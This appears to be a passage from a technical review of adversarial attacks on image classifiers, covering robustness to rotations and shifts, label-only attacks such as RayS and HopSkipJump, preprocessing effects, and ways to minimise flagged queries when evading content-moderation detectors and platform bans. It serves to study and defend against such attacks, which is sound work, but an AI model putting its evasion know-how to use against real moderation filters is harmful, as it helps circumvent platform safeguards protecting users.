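Augmentation improves a network's performance on a typical rotation, but an attacker looks for the worst one. The ImageNet network trained with rotations of up to 30° classified 69% of randomly transformed pictures correctly, up from 63%. For most pictures, only a small share of the possible transformations cause an error, so training on random ones seldom includes them.

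Each time a picture came up in training, Engstrom and colleagues therefore drew ten random transformations of it and trained on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as standard training, but it raised accuracy under grid search to 53% without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Their other remedy needs no retraining. The system makes several copies of each submitted picture with small random rotations and shifts, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. An attacker must then find an angle at which most of the nearby rotations and shifts also fool the network. Each copy adds to the running time.

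Voting combined with worst-of-ten training gave 56% accuracy on ImageNet under grid search, compared with 34% for the best network with augmentation alone. Most of the gain came from the training. The combined system classified 75% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the attacker still succeeded on about a quarter of those.

Voting can also reduce accuracy. On digits with standard training, accuracy under grid search fell from 26% to 19%. If the attacker has already tilted a picture by 30°, the system may rotate it further, to 45°, and a network trained only on upright digits is unlikely to classify it correctly.

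Some newer remedies classify only one chosen version of the picture. Shifman and Weiss score every possible crop and send only the highest-scoring one to the network. If the picture moves by a few pixels, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels. Even a fixed random filter can produce the scores, because they don't have to locate the object. With this filter, DINOv2 kept its label under the worst nine-pixel shift on 90% of pictures, up from 84%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

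Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, do something similar for rotations and changes of lighting. Their system generates several versions of a picture, uses two large pretrained models to pick the most typical-looking one, and classifies it. In a small test on CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by multiples of 45°, accuracy was about 72% with either this method or augmentation alone, and 73% with both. The method works with an existing classifier, but it has to run the large models on every version of every picture. It also guarantees only that if the system always picks the same version of a picture, it will always give the same answer, which may be wrong.

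### Why robustness to pixel noise does not carry over

A common defence against adversarial examples is to train a network on pictures with small worst-case changes to their pixels. Engstrom and colleagues found that this training gave almost no benefit against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, the specially trained network had 6% accuracy under grid search, compared with 3% for an ordinary network, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 12 points lower. On digits it did far worse than the ordinary network, with 1% accuracy compared with 26%. This gap came from shifts. A grid of shifts alone reduced the specially trained network to 34% and the ordinary one to 90%, while rotations alone reduced both to just over 70%.

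This kind of training teaches a network to keep its answer as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small limit. Rotating or shifting a picture usually changes some pixels by more than that, so the result lies well outside the range the training covered. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

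Protection against one simple transformation often fails to extend to another. The design changes described in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) made a network much steadier under shifts but did not help significantly against rotation or scaling. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well DINOv2's internal features could be used to outline the objects in a picture. The score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.76 both for unaltered pictures and for pictures shifted with wraparound at the edges, but dropped to 0.46 after a quarter turn.

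A network can withstand one kind of shift and still fail on another. Shifman and Weiss tested a network whose design guarantees the same label when a picture is shifted and wraps around, so that the column of pixels leaving on one side reappears on the other. When a real camera moves, a new column comes into view instead, so the guarantee no longer holds. For 12% of pictures, at least one camera-like shift of up to nine pixels changed the network's label.

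How the empty corners are filled can also affect accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotated and shifted pictures with black corners, and its accuracy was 60% under a grid search that also used black. When the search filled the corners with a mirror image instead, accuracy fell to 41%. Training on both kinds of fill gave 57% and 53% respectively, but the defenders had to know which fills to include.

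## Finding the decision boundary from yes-or-no answers

An attacker who tries a fixed list of rotations learns only whether each one succeeded. Using each answer to choose the next query is far more efficient, even when the classifier returns only a label.

The basic tool is binary search. An attacker starts with one flagged picture and one acceptable picture, and blends them in different proportions. Somewhere between the two, the classifier's answer changes. The attacker tests the halfway blend. If the classifier flags it, the answer must change somewhere between that blend and the acceptable picture; otherwise, it must change in the other half. Each query halves the range left to search, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length. The attacker then has a point on the decision boundary, but it may look nothing like the picture they wanted to post. Finding a boundary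 point close to that picture is harder.

### What the theory guarantees

Lowd and Meek asked how many queries it takes to find a near-optimal evasion, one within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal cost. They counted a search as efficient if the number of queries is polynomial, growing no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. With exponential growth, each added feature multiplies the number of queries, and the search soon becomes impractical.

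Lowd and Meek's method reconstructs the boundary of a linear classifier. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, the attacker first finds points where the classifier's answer changes, then runs one line search per feature to estimate the weights. The attacker can then use simple arithmetic to find the lowest-cost evasion.

Nelson and colleagues extend the result to classifiers whose flagged class or accepted class is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex and a crescent is not. The extended result covers linear filters, whose classes are both convex, and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere and flag the rest.

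Suppose the flagged class is convex and the cost is the weighted sum of the changes. With two features, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the input the attacker wants. With more features, the shape has two corners per feature, and each corner changes a single feature, either up or down. The attacker queries the corners. If the classifier flags them all, it must also flag everything between them, because the flagged class is convex, so no evasion costs less than C. If it doesn't flag one of the corners, that corner is an evasion that costs C. The attacker then repeats the test, with a larger C if every corner was flagged and a smaller C otherwise.

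Suppose the minimal cost lies between 1 and 16, and the attacker will accept anything within 10% of it. The first diamond has a cost of 4, the geometric mean of the two bounds, and five rounds are enough. With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries, so the search takes at most 10,000. Nelson and colleagues also give a variant whose query count grows more slowly as the attacker demands more precision. They prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features.

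This search leaves most of the boundary unexplored, which is what makes it efficient. Reconstructing a convex boundary can take exponentially many queries.

A convex accepted class is harder to search, because the diamond can touch it along a side while every corner is still flagged. Nelson and colleagues instead sample random points inside the accepted class and repeatedly discard regions that cannot contain an evasion that requires a smaller change. The number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. This growth is polynomial, but the fifth power of 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, is nearly 3 × 10¹⁷.

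The guarantee also depends on how the attacker measures cost. With Euclidean distance and a convex flagged class, Nelson and colleagues prove that any method needs at least this many queries in the worst case:

α^((D − 2)/2), where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

Here D is the number of features. With 100 features and an attacker who will accept a change 50% larger than the minimum, α is 1.8 and the formula gives more than 3 trillion queries. The inputs within a given Euclidean distance of the original input form a ball, which has no corners, and enclosing it tightly in many dimensions takes an enormous number of flagged points.

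These theorems assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can submit any combination of values. The classifier must stay fixed and always give the same answer to the same input. The attacker also needs one accepted example to start from, although Nelson and colleagues show how to find one.

Deep networks break the assumption of convexity, because a network that flags two pictures may not flag every blend of them. So a ring of flagged corners no longer rules out an evasion inside it. The corner search would also be impractical. One round on a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels could take 301,056 queries, each changing a single colour value, and so small a change would rarely alter the network's answer. Attacks on networks therefore look for an evasion that is close enough, without proving that no closer one exists.

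### Turning labels into distances

Debenedetti and colleagues show that most decision-based attacks on networks share a plan. The attacker starts at the original picture x and picks a direction θ, which sets how much each pixel value rises or falls relative to the others. The distance to the boundary in that direction is:

g(θ) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r × θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y

As before, f is the classifier and y is the picture's true class. The attack searches for the direction with the smallest g, the distance from the picture to the decision boundary. In each round it measures this distance in the current direction, looks for a better direction, and sets how far to turn towards it.

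All of this takes only two kinds of operation:

- A distance measurement is a binary search along one direction, between the original picture and a misclassified one. It typically takes about ten queries and gives a number.
- A single check is one query in a new direction, at the distance where the boundary lay in the old one. If the classifier gets that point wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction. The check doesn't reveal how much closer.

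A picture with only two values, a and b, can illustrate one round. Both are measured as changes from the original, so the original is at (0, 0). The classifier flags any picture for which 3a + 4b is less than 12. The attacker doesn't know this rule but has an accepted picture at (6, 0).

1. The attacker measures the distance along the line to (6, 0). Queries at distances 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.125 and 3.9375 return flagged, accepted, flagged, accepted and flagged, so the boundary is about 4 away.
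2. The attacker checks two new directions at distance 4. Turning 10° upwards leads to (3.94, 0.69), where 3a + 4b is 14.6 and the classifier accepts the picture. Turning 10° downwards leads to (3.94, −0.69), where the sum is 9.0 and the classifier flags it. The boundary must be closer in the upward direction.
3. The attacker tries turning upwards by 20°, 40° and 80°, and measures distances of about 2.87, 2.46 and 2.69. The last is worse than the one before, so the attacker keeps 40°.

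With five queries per measurement, this round takes 22 queries and cuts the distance from 4 to 2.46. The shortest possible distance is 2.4, at an angle of about 53°, and a second round with smaller turns would come closer to it.

### Five ways to choose a direction

When an input has only two values, the attacker can turn either up or down. A photograph has many more values, so the attacker can turn in a vast number of directions, and attacks differ mainly in how they choose among them.

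- Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), begins with a large change that already fools the classifier, such as a picture of something else. It makes small random moves and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the original while it stays misclassified. It uses only single checks.
- OPT picks n random changes of direction, r₁ to rₙ, and measures the boundary distance dᵢ after each. If d is the current distance, the new direction comes from the average of (d − dᵢ) × rᵢ. Changes that shorten the distance a lot therefore count most, but each one costs a full binary search.
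- Sign-OPT replaces each of those measurements with a single check. It averages zᵢ × rᵢ, where zᵢ is +1 if the boundary is closer and −1 if it is not.
- HopSkipJump makes almost the same estimate from random points around its current position on the boundary. It then takes a large step and halves it until the new point is misclassified.
- RayS raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, so a direction is just a list of pluses and minuses. It flips all the signs in one block of the picture, uses a single check to see if the boundary is now closer, and measures the new distance only if it is. The blocks get smaller as the search goes on.

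RayS is designed for limits on the largest change to any value. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *GuidedRay* that it considers only whether to raise or lower each value because strong white-box attacks under such a limit often end up changing every value by the full amount allowed.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran all five attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where any wrong label counted as success. They recorded the median number of queries each attack took to bring the median distance down to a target:

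| Attack | Target distance | Total queries | Share spent on single checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Euclidean, 10 | 9,731 | 2% |
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean, 10 | 4,555 | 100% |
| Sign-OPT | Euclidean, 10 | 2,873 | 77% |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean, 10 | 1,752 | 93% |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change, 8/255 | 3,591 | 92% |
| RayS | Largest change, 8/255 | 328 | 36% |

Sign-OPT needs less than a third as many queries as OPT, although the two differ mainly in how they judge each random direction. Many rough answers are therefore more useful than a few precise ones, at least when every query counts equally. RayS needs about an eleventh of HopSkipJump's queries under the same limit. But it keeps only steps that help immediately, so it tends to get stuck before it finds very small changes, and HopSkipJump overtakes it if the attacker can make enough queries.

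The two targets are similar in size. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 picture by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 12.

### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks need many fewer queries, partly because they start in a better direction. RayS starts by moving every value the same way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, found that the boundary of a ResNet-50 was on average 0.518 away in that direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack starts with a random pattern that has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the picture. Making the pattern takes no queries, and the boundary was only 0.078 away in its direction. The attack then flips whole patches of the pattern, whereas RayS cuts the picture into equal blocks that may split a patch.

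They tested both attacks on 200 ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 0.05 on the change to any value. With at most 50 queries per picture, their attack succeeded on 55% and RayS on 16.5%. With at most 1,000, their attack succeeded on 97.5% and RayS on 89.5%, and the median successful attack took 36 queries for theirs and 226 for RayS. The median of 36 is not directly comparable with the 328 in the table above, because it leaves out failures and the limit on changes is looser, at nearly 13/255.

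Networks trained to resist small pixel changes were harder to fool. Against one such network, the new attack succeeded on about half of the ImageNet pictures within 1,000 queries, only slightly more than RayS did.

The theorem that requires at least one query per feature concerns an attacker who insists on a near-minimal change and faces the worst possible convex classifier. An attack on a picture with 150,528 values can succeed with 36 queries because attackers of image networks accept any change within the limit that fools the network, and there are usually many. They also don't need to know the gradient accurately. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which finding the right sign for the most influential 20–30% of values was enough to succeed more than 70% of the time.

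The search still has to exploit the structure of pictures. Liu and colleagues calculate that an attacker drawing random lists of plus and minus signs for a CIFAR-10 picture might need about 15 trillion for a 50% chance of finding one only weakly aligned with the gradient (a cosine similarity of 0.1). Patches work much better because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction.

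For Euclidean distance, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARS-OPT, which adds momentum to Sign-OPT so that each turn also depends on earlier turns. The paper proves that an idealised version approaches the best direction faster than Sign-OPT, but the proof assumes that the distance g is a smooth, convex function of the direction, which a deep network does not guarantee.

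Their measurements on Inception-v4, an image network, suggest that momentum is not the main source of the improvement. The table gives the average Euclidean distance reached after a fixed number of queries. The pictures are 299 pixels wide, so these distances cannot be compared with the target of 10 above.

| Attack | After 2,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 |
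| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 |
| ARS-OPT with fewer dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 |
| ARS-OPT with two substitute models | 9.91 | 3.05 |

After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT alone does no better than Sign-OPT on one network, although it beat Sign-OPT on another, a Swin Transformer. The large gains come from two additions to ARS-OPT. The first draws the random changes from a space of 56 × 56 pixels, which has 9,408 values instead of 268,203. The second uses information from models that the attacker can inspect.

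All of these figures are for attacks that accept any wrong label. Forcing a particular label is harder. After 10,000 queries on Inception-v4, HopSkipJump's average distance was 32.95 when it had to produce a chosen label, nearly three times its average when any wrong label was enough.

Yuan and colleagues show that even finding a starting direction that leads to the desired label is difficult. They took a picture of the desired class and raised or lowered each value in the original according to whether the matching value in that picture was higher or lower. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 39% of these directions reached the desired label at some distance. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 10% did, and directions taken from pictures of other classes succeeded 0.5% of the time. Their attack therefore tests a varied set of starting directions with one query each before refining any of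 them. A detector with only two answers largely removes this problem for the attacker, since any wrong answer is the desired one.

### Rounding, resizing and cropping

Laboratory attacks usually submit unrounded colour values directly to a network. Real services accept image files, whose colour values move in steps of 1/255, and often resize or crop an image before classifying it.

Rounding pixel values hides small improvements. Suppose the boundary is 10/255 away in the current direction and 9.6/255 away in a new one. The attacker can test a change of 9/255 or 10/255 but nothing in between, so the new direction looks no better and a greedy attack such as RayS discards it. In the laboratory, RayS measures distances to within 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step an image file allows.

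When Debenedetti and colleagues ran RayS on a commercial detector of adult images, they had to use the coarser steps. They report results at a median change of 32/255, four times the change in their laboratory tests. The alterations were visible but did not change what the pictures showed. The researchers think rounding probably made this detector harder to evade.

Rounding doesn't always mean that an attack will need many queries. Liu and colleagues tested four commercial services that label photographs. With a limit of 0.05, their attack changed the top label for 75% to 100% of the pictures, and the median successful attack took 21 to 23 queries. Changing a general label is probably easier than evading a detector, because the service may only have switched from one reasonable description to another.

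Resizing can do more damage to an attack than rounding. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, attacked a ResNet-18 with and without a processing step in front of it. The table gives the average Euclidean distance that HopSkipJump reached when any wrong label counted:

| Step before the classifier | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker allows for it |
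|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels wide | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, keeping the nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bicubic blending | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear blending | 25.5 | 6.0 |

Cropping discards any changes the attacker makes near the edges. Resizing by keeping the nearest pixel discards about 95% of the pixels, so most of each random change never reaches the network and the answer reveals little about that change. More queries do not solve the problem. In a test with another attack, the distance stopped falling after about 10,000 queries and stayed well above what an informed attacker achieved.

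An attacker who knows how the service resizes pictures can run the whole search on small pictures that the service will pass to the network unchanged. The attacker then calculates the smallest change to the full-size picture that makes it shrink to the successful small one. This calculation has an exact solution for the common resizing methods. It has none for rounding and JPEG compression, so Sitawarin and colleagues steer the random changes towards ones that survive the processing.

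With fairly strong JPEG compression in place, the unaware attack reached a distance of 9.2 and the informed attack reached 1.5, which is less than the 3.6 on the network alone. Compression that hinders a weak attack may therefore offer no protection against a better one. The informed attack gained less over the unaware one when a neural network compressed or cleaned up the picture first. In one such case, the distance fell only from 25.1 to 15.8.

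An outsider can also work out what the processing is. Sitawarin and colleagues first find two almost identical pictures that get different labels, so that nearly any disturbance will make the labels agree. They then guess a processing step and make changes to both pictures that this step would erase. The labels cannot change if the guess is right, but at least one probably will if it is wrong. On ten publicly hosted models, identifying a common type of resizing took about 49 queries on average, and identifying one from a much wider range of sizes took about 632. The attacker has to do this only once for each service.

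Knowing the preprocessing mattered more than the choice of attack. With nearest-pixel resizing, Sign-OPT was the weakest of the three attacks that knew the preprocessing, yet it reached a distance of 5.8, compared with 16.5 for HopSkipJump, the best of those that didn't (smaller is better).

### Using scores or a substitute model

If the classifier returns scores, the attacker does not need to find the boundary first. A score-based attack makes many small changes to an input and estimates the gradient from how far each one moves the score, which works anywhere in the input space. Labels are informative only near the boundary, because a small change elsewhere almost never alters them, and OPT needs a whole binary search to get one number. Hiding the scores therefore slows an attack, but RayS shows that a few hundred labels can be enough.

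In a transfer attack, the attacker does all the searching on the substitute model, so the target's operator sees nothing until the attacker submits the result. But if the result fails, the attacker can't correct it without querying the target. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* argues that label-only attacks are easier to apply than transfer attacks and need less knowledge.

Many recent attacks take likely directions from a substitute model and use queries to test how good each one is. Liu and colleagues warn that such methods do much worse when the substitute has a different design from the target or was built for a different kind of picture, although using several substitutes helps.

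Xu and colleagues' results on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, show how much the choice of substitute matters. They attacked a version with a transformer design. After 2,000 queries without a substitute, the average distance was 47.42. Hints from ResNet-50, which has a different design, reduced it to 26.18. Hints from ConViT, whose design is closer to the target's, reduced it to 20.80, and hints from both reduced it to 18.67.

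Hints from a substitute model can also waste queries. On the Swin Transformer, the lower-dimensional version of ARS-OPT reached a better (smaller) distance after 10,000 queries without a substitute (3.99) than with hints from ResNet-50 (4.31).

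## The cost of queries that get flagged

Researchers usually compare decision-based attacks by the total number of queries, which counts every query equally. That is fair for a paid labelling service, which charges the same fee whatever label it returns. By contrast, a social media platform simply posts a picture that its filter accepts, but if the filter flags the picture, the platform blocks it and may restrict or close the account. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that an attacker of such a system should care more about the number of flagged queries than about the total.

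### Two prices for a query

They write the attacker's cost as:

cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the cost of any query in time, bandwidth or fees, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Suppose c₀ is 1 and c_flagged is 100. An attack that makes 300 queries, 200 of them flagged, costs 20,300, while one that makes 1,000 queries, 50 of them flagged, costs 6,000.

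A query counts as flagged if the classifier labels it forbidden, whether or not the label is correct. A picture of a puppy that a filter misclassifies as pornography is a flagged query, while a forbidden picture that gets through is unflagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues also counted how many of the five attacks' queries the ResNet-50 flagged. ImageNet has no forbidden class, so they treated the picture's original label as the flag and every other label as acceptance. These are the medians at the point where each attack reached its target distance:

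| Attack | Target distance | Flagged queries | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Euclidean, 10 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean, 10 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Euclidean, 10 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean, 10 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change, 8/255 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | Largest change, 8/255 | 244 | 74% |

The classifier can be expected to flag about half the queries of an attack that works close to the decision boundary, since roughly half fall on each side. The share is higher for RayS, partly because the classifier flags 78% of the queries in its binary searches. This is probably because a new direction usually shortens the distance to the boundary only a little, so the boundary lies near the accepted end of the search range and most of the halfway points fall on the flagged side.

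Attacks that use scores would probably raise even more alarms. They typically start from the original picture and move away from it, so the classifier flags every query until one succeeds. A transfer attack raises no alarms during its search, but it fails more often. If the attacker wants to train the substitute model on the target's outputs, they also need flagged examples, and collecting those raises alarms.

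### Dropping eggs

To reduce the number of flagged queries, Debenedetti and colleagues borrow from a well-known puzzle. Someone with a single egg has to find the highest floor of an N-floor building from which the egg can fall without breaking. The only method sure to find it is to drop the egg from the first floor, then the second, and so on until it breaks.

An attacker can measure the distance to the boundary by starting from a picture that the classifier accepts and searching towards the original, unwanted picture. Binary search starts halfway between the two, and about half of its queries are flagged. A line search moves from the accepted picture in small steps and stops at the first flag, so only one of its queries is flagged.

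With two eggs, the attacker can climb in big steps until the first egg breaks, then go back to the last safe floor and climb one floor at a time. For 1,000 floors, the big steps should be about 32 floors, the square root of 1,000, so each stage takes at most about 32 queries. With k eggs and N floors, the number of queries grows as the k-th root of N.

The searches also differ in how much the attacker learns from each flagged query. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if yes and no are equally likely, and finding one step among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Binary search needs about 10 queries, of which 5 are flagged, so the attacker learns 2 bits per flagged query. That rises to 5 bits with the two-stage search and 10 with the full line search.

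Which search is cheapest depends on the price of a flag. With c₀ = 1, the costs for 1,000 steps are:

| Search | Queries | Flagged | c_flagged = 10 | c_flagged = 1,000 | c_flagged = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | About 10 | About 5 | 60 | 5,010 | 50,010 |
| Two-stage line search | Up to 64 | 2 | 84 | 2,064 | 20,064 |
| Full line search | Up to 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

Binary search has the lowest total cost of the three until c_flagged reaches 18. The two-stage search has the lowest from there to 936, and the full line search above that. A three-stage search with steps of 100, 10 and 1 takes at most about 30 queries, 3 of them flagged, and would have a lower total cost than any of these when c_flagged is between 10 and 34.

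The table shows the worst case for the line searches. If the boundary is equally likely to be at any step, they make about half as many queries on average, and the switching points fall from 18 and 936 to roughly 8 and 470.

Some attacks can avoid even the one flagged query. RayS keeps any direction that brings the boundary closer, so it doesn't need the exact new distance. It can stop searching once the distance is clearly shorter than before, often without any flagged queries.

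A single check, which tests only whether the boundary is closer in some new direction, is harder to improve. About half of these checks are flagged, which again gives 2 bits per flagged query. To do better, the attacker would have to pick directions that the classifier is likely to accept, but finding those directions is the purpose of the checks.

Counting only flagged queries reverses the ranking of OPT and Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT needs fewer total queries because it replaces OPT's distance measurements with single checks. But each of those checks uses half a flagged query on average and gives only a yes or no, while OPT's line search measures a distance precisely with one flagged query. OPT therefore gets its extra precision for only half a flagged query more per measurement.

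Debenedetti and colleagues also prove that, for an attack that runs for T rounds on a picture with d values, the number of flagged queries grows as T²/d with OPT's method and as T² × d with Sign-OPT's. The ratio is d², which is more than 9 million for a CIFAR-10 picture. However, the proof has limited relevance to practical attacks because it has OPT try T/d directions in each round, which is less than one when T is smaller than d. In the experiments, OPT's advantage was far smaller.

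### What the rebuilt attacks saved

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt four attacks around line searches. They tested them on the ResNet-50, on a version of it retrained to pick out dogs, and on an open detector of adult images. Each attack could draw at most 1,000 flagged queries per picture, on the grounds that any system that monitors its users would stop an attacker who drew more. The rebuilt attacks needed between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. On the ResNet-50, full line searches had these effects:

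| Attack | Flagged queries before | Reduced by a factor of | Unflagged queries increased by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4,975 | 7.3 | 352 |
| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 1.8 | 387 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1.6 | 1,419 |
| RayS | 244 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The first three attacks, which minimise Euclidean distance, reduce flagged queries by making far more queries overall. According to the paper's text, they make 350 to 1,420 times more queries in total, but its table applies the same figures to unflagged queries only. Even if the table is right, the rebuilt HopSkipJump makes about 1.1 million unflagged queries for one picture to avoid roughly 340 flagged ones. That is worthwhile only if avoiding one flag justifies making about 3,300 ordinary queries, or about 7,300 if the increase applies to the total. Debenedetti and colleagues think these Euclidean attacks are probably impractical.

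Two-stage searches need far fewer queries overall but avoid fewer flagged ones. With a two-stage search, OPT makes only 4.6 times as many unflagged queries, but about 1,200 of its queries are flagged, more than with the original HopSkipJump.

With a full line search, RayS needed between 103 and 181 flagged queries on the three classifiers, while HopSkipJump needed 7 to 17 times as many under the same limit on changes. A version of RayS with a two-stage search that stops early reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.8 compared with the original RayS. It also made 8% fewer unflagged queries, so an attacker would prefer it even if being flagged had no consequences.

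The most realistic test was on the commercial detector of adult images, which rates each picture from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to be unacceptable. Debenedetti and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a flag and attacked 200 pictures. To reach a median change of 32/255 (the paper prints "32/355" in places), the original RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The rebuilt version needed 311 queries, an increase of 38% (the paper gives 21%), and 79 of them were flagged. It therefore made 86 more queries but drew 93 fewer flags, so it costs the attacker less unless a flag costs less than an ordinary query.

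Using this detector cost the same for every picture, and nobody was penalised for flagged ones. To estimate how flags would affect an attacker elsewhere, Debenedetti and colleagues applied rules like those of Meta, which owns Facebook, and assumed that each account could be used for seven violations. For a single picture, the rebuilt attack would then need about 12 accounts and the original about 25. Under Meta's rules in 2023, however, a seventh violation brought only a one-day ban on posting, and a tenth brought a 30-day ban. An attacker willing to wait a day could use each account for ten violations, which would lower the numbers to 8 and 18.

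### Searching at any price

The rebuilt attacks are designed as if an attacker could make unlimited unflagged queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that these queries also use up accounts. They use the limits of X, formerly Twitter, as an example. X allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after perhaps ten violations. By their count, the rebuilt HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, and the unflagged ones about 400.

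Debenedetti and colleagues' results imply a less extreme ratio, of roughly 190,000 unflagged queries per 100 flagged. That many queries would still take about 80 accounts, so the objection holds. But the objection assumes that the attacker opens a new account on reaching the daily limit instead of waiting until the next day. An attacker who waited could make a million posts from ten accounts in about six weeks.

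Salmani and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to an unflagged query and c* to a flagged one. With c₀ = 1 in the earlier formula, c* equals c_flagged + 1, because the cost of a flagged query includes the base cost. They then adapt each part of an attack to the value of c*.

Their asymmetric search divides the remaining range in the ratio 1 : c*, with the short part next to the accepted picture. If c* is 9 and there are 1,000 steps, the first query is at step 100. If the classifier accepts it, 900 steps remain, and the next query is 90 steps further, at step 190. If the classifier flags it, the boundary lies within the first 100 steps, and the next query is at step 10.

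If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, the first query has a one in ten chance of costing 9 and otherwise costs 1. Its average cost is 1.8, compared with 5 for a query at the halfway point. The attacker learns less from it, 0.47 bits instead of 1, but the cost per bit still falls from 5 to 3.8. A first query about 18% of the way along would lower the cost per bit to about 3.6, so Salmani and colleagues are not quite right that the one in ten split minimises the expected cost.

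When c* is 1, the method is ordinary binary search, and when c* is at least as large as the number of steps, it is a full line search. Salmani and colleagues prove that its expected cost for N steps is below:

2c* × ⌈log N / log(c* + 1)⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 1,000 steps and a c* of 1,000, the bound is 2,000, and binary search costs about 5,000. In a test on 100 pictures with the same c*, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as asymmetric search. The underlying problem is older than these attacks. *(α, β) Fibonacci Search* (2010) defines a search through a sorted list in which "true" and "false" answers have different costs, for instance when an overestimate takes a computer two operations and an underestimate takes one.

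A better search helps HopSkipJump only a little, because the attack spends most of its queries estimating the gradient from single checks at random points near the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues saw no easy way to make these checks get flagged less often, so they replaced them with OPT's distance measurements. Salmani and colleagues keep the checks but shift the centre of the random points away from the original picture, into the region the classifier accepts, so fewer of them are flagged. To correct for the shift, the attack gives the rarer answer more weight. If the classifier accepts 90% of the points, each flagged point counts nine times as much as an accepted one.

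Suppose c* is 1,000 and the attacker's budget allows 100 unshifted checks, half of them flagged. If a shift raises the accepted share to 90%, the same budget allows 496 checks. About 50 are still flagged, so the attacker gets nearly 400 extra answers without any extra alarms. Each answer is less informative about the gradient than before, but with the extra answers, the overall estimate aligns with the true gradient about 60% better, by Salmani and colleagues' formula. The formula assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around the attacker's position, which may not hold for every model.

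They added both changes to HopSkipJump and to two other attacks that estimate gradients, GeoDA and CGBA. SurFree, which tries random directions without estimating a gradient, needed only the new search. The table shows the median Euclidean distance each attack reached on a transformer network, with a c* of 1,000 and a total budget of 250,000:

| Attack | Original | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 22.46 | 10.74 |
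| SurFree | 16.12 | 6.35 |
| GeoDA | 9.83 | 4.35 |
| CGBA | 9.67 | 5.61 |

These distances are 42% to 61% smaller. The paper's summary gives a lower figure, with improvements of up to 40% in some settings. The version published the following year, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (2026), makes clear that this figure measures the size of the change to the picture, not the attacker's costs.

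The adapted attacks also beat Debenedetti and colleagues' rebuilt HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50, even when only flagged queries counted. They did so although they were designed to balance flagged queries against unflagged ones, while the rebuilt HopSkipJump was designed only to avoid flagged queries. This is probably because the adapted attacks kept the more efficient way of estimating the gradient.

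### How many alarms an operator would tolerate

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of flagged queries to a few hundred, but argue that this is still plenty to alert a defender. They compare the defence to a login system that locks users out after several wrong passwords, without needing to know whether the next guess would be right. In their view, researchers have allowed attackers unlimited guesses because they study the classifier without the system around it.

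This objection also applies to the newer attacks. In Salmani and colleagues' tests, a budget of 250,000 at a c* of 1,000 allowed at most 250 flagged queries. When they cut the budget to 15,000, which allowed at most 15, every attack on the same network stayed at a distance of about 70, no better than with a budget of 1,000. If an operator could reliably stop an attacker after 15 flags, none of these attacks would have worked.

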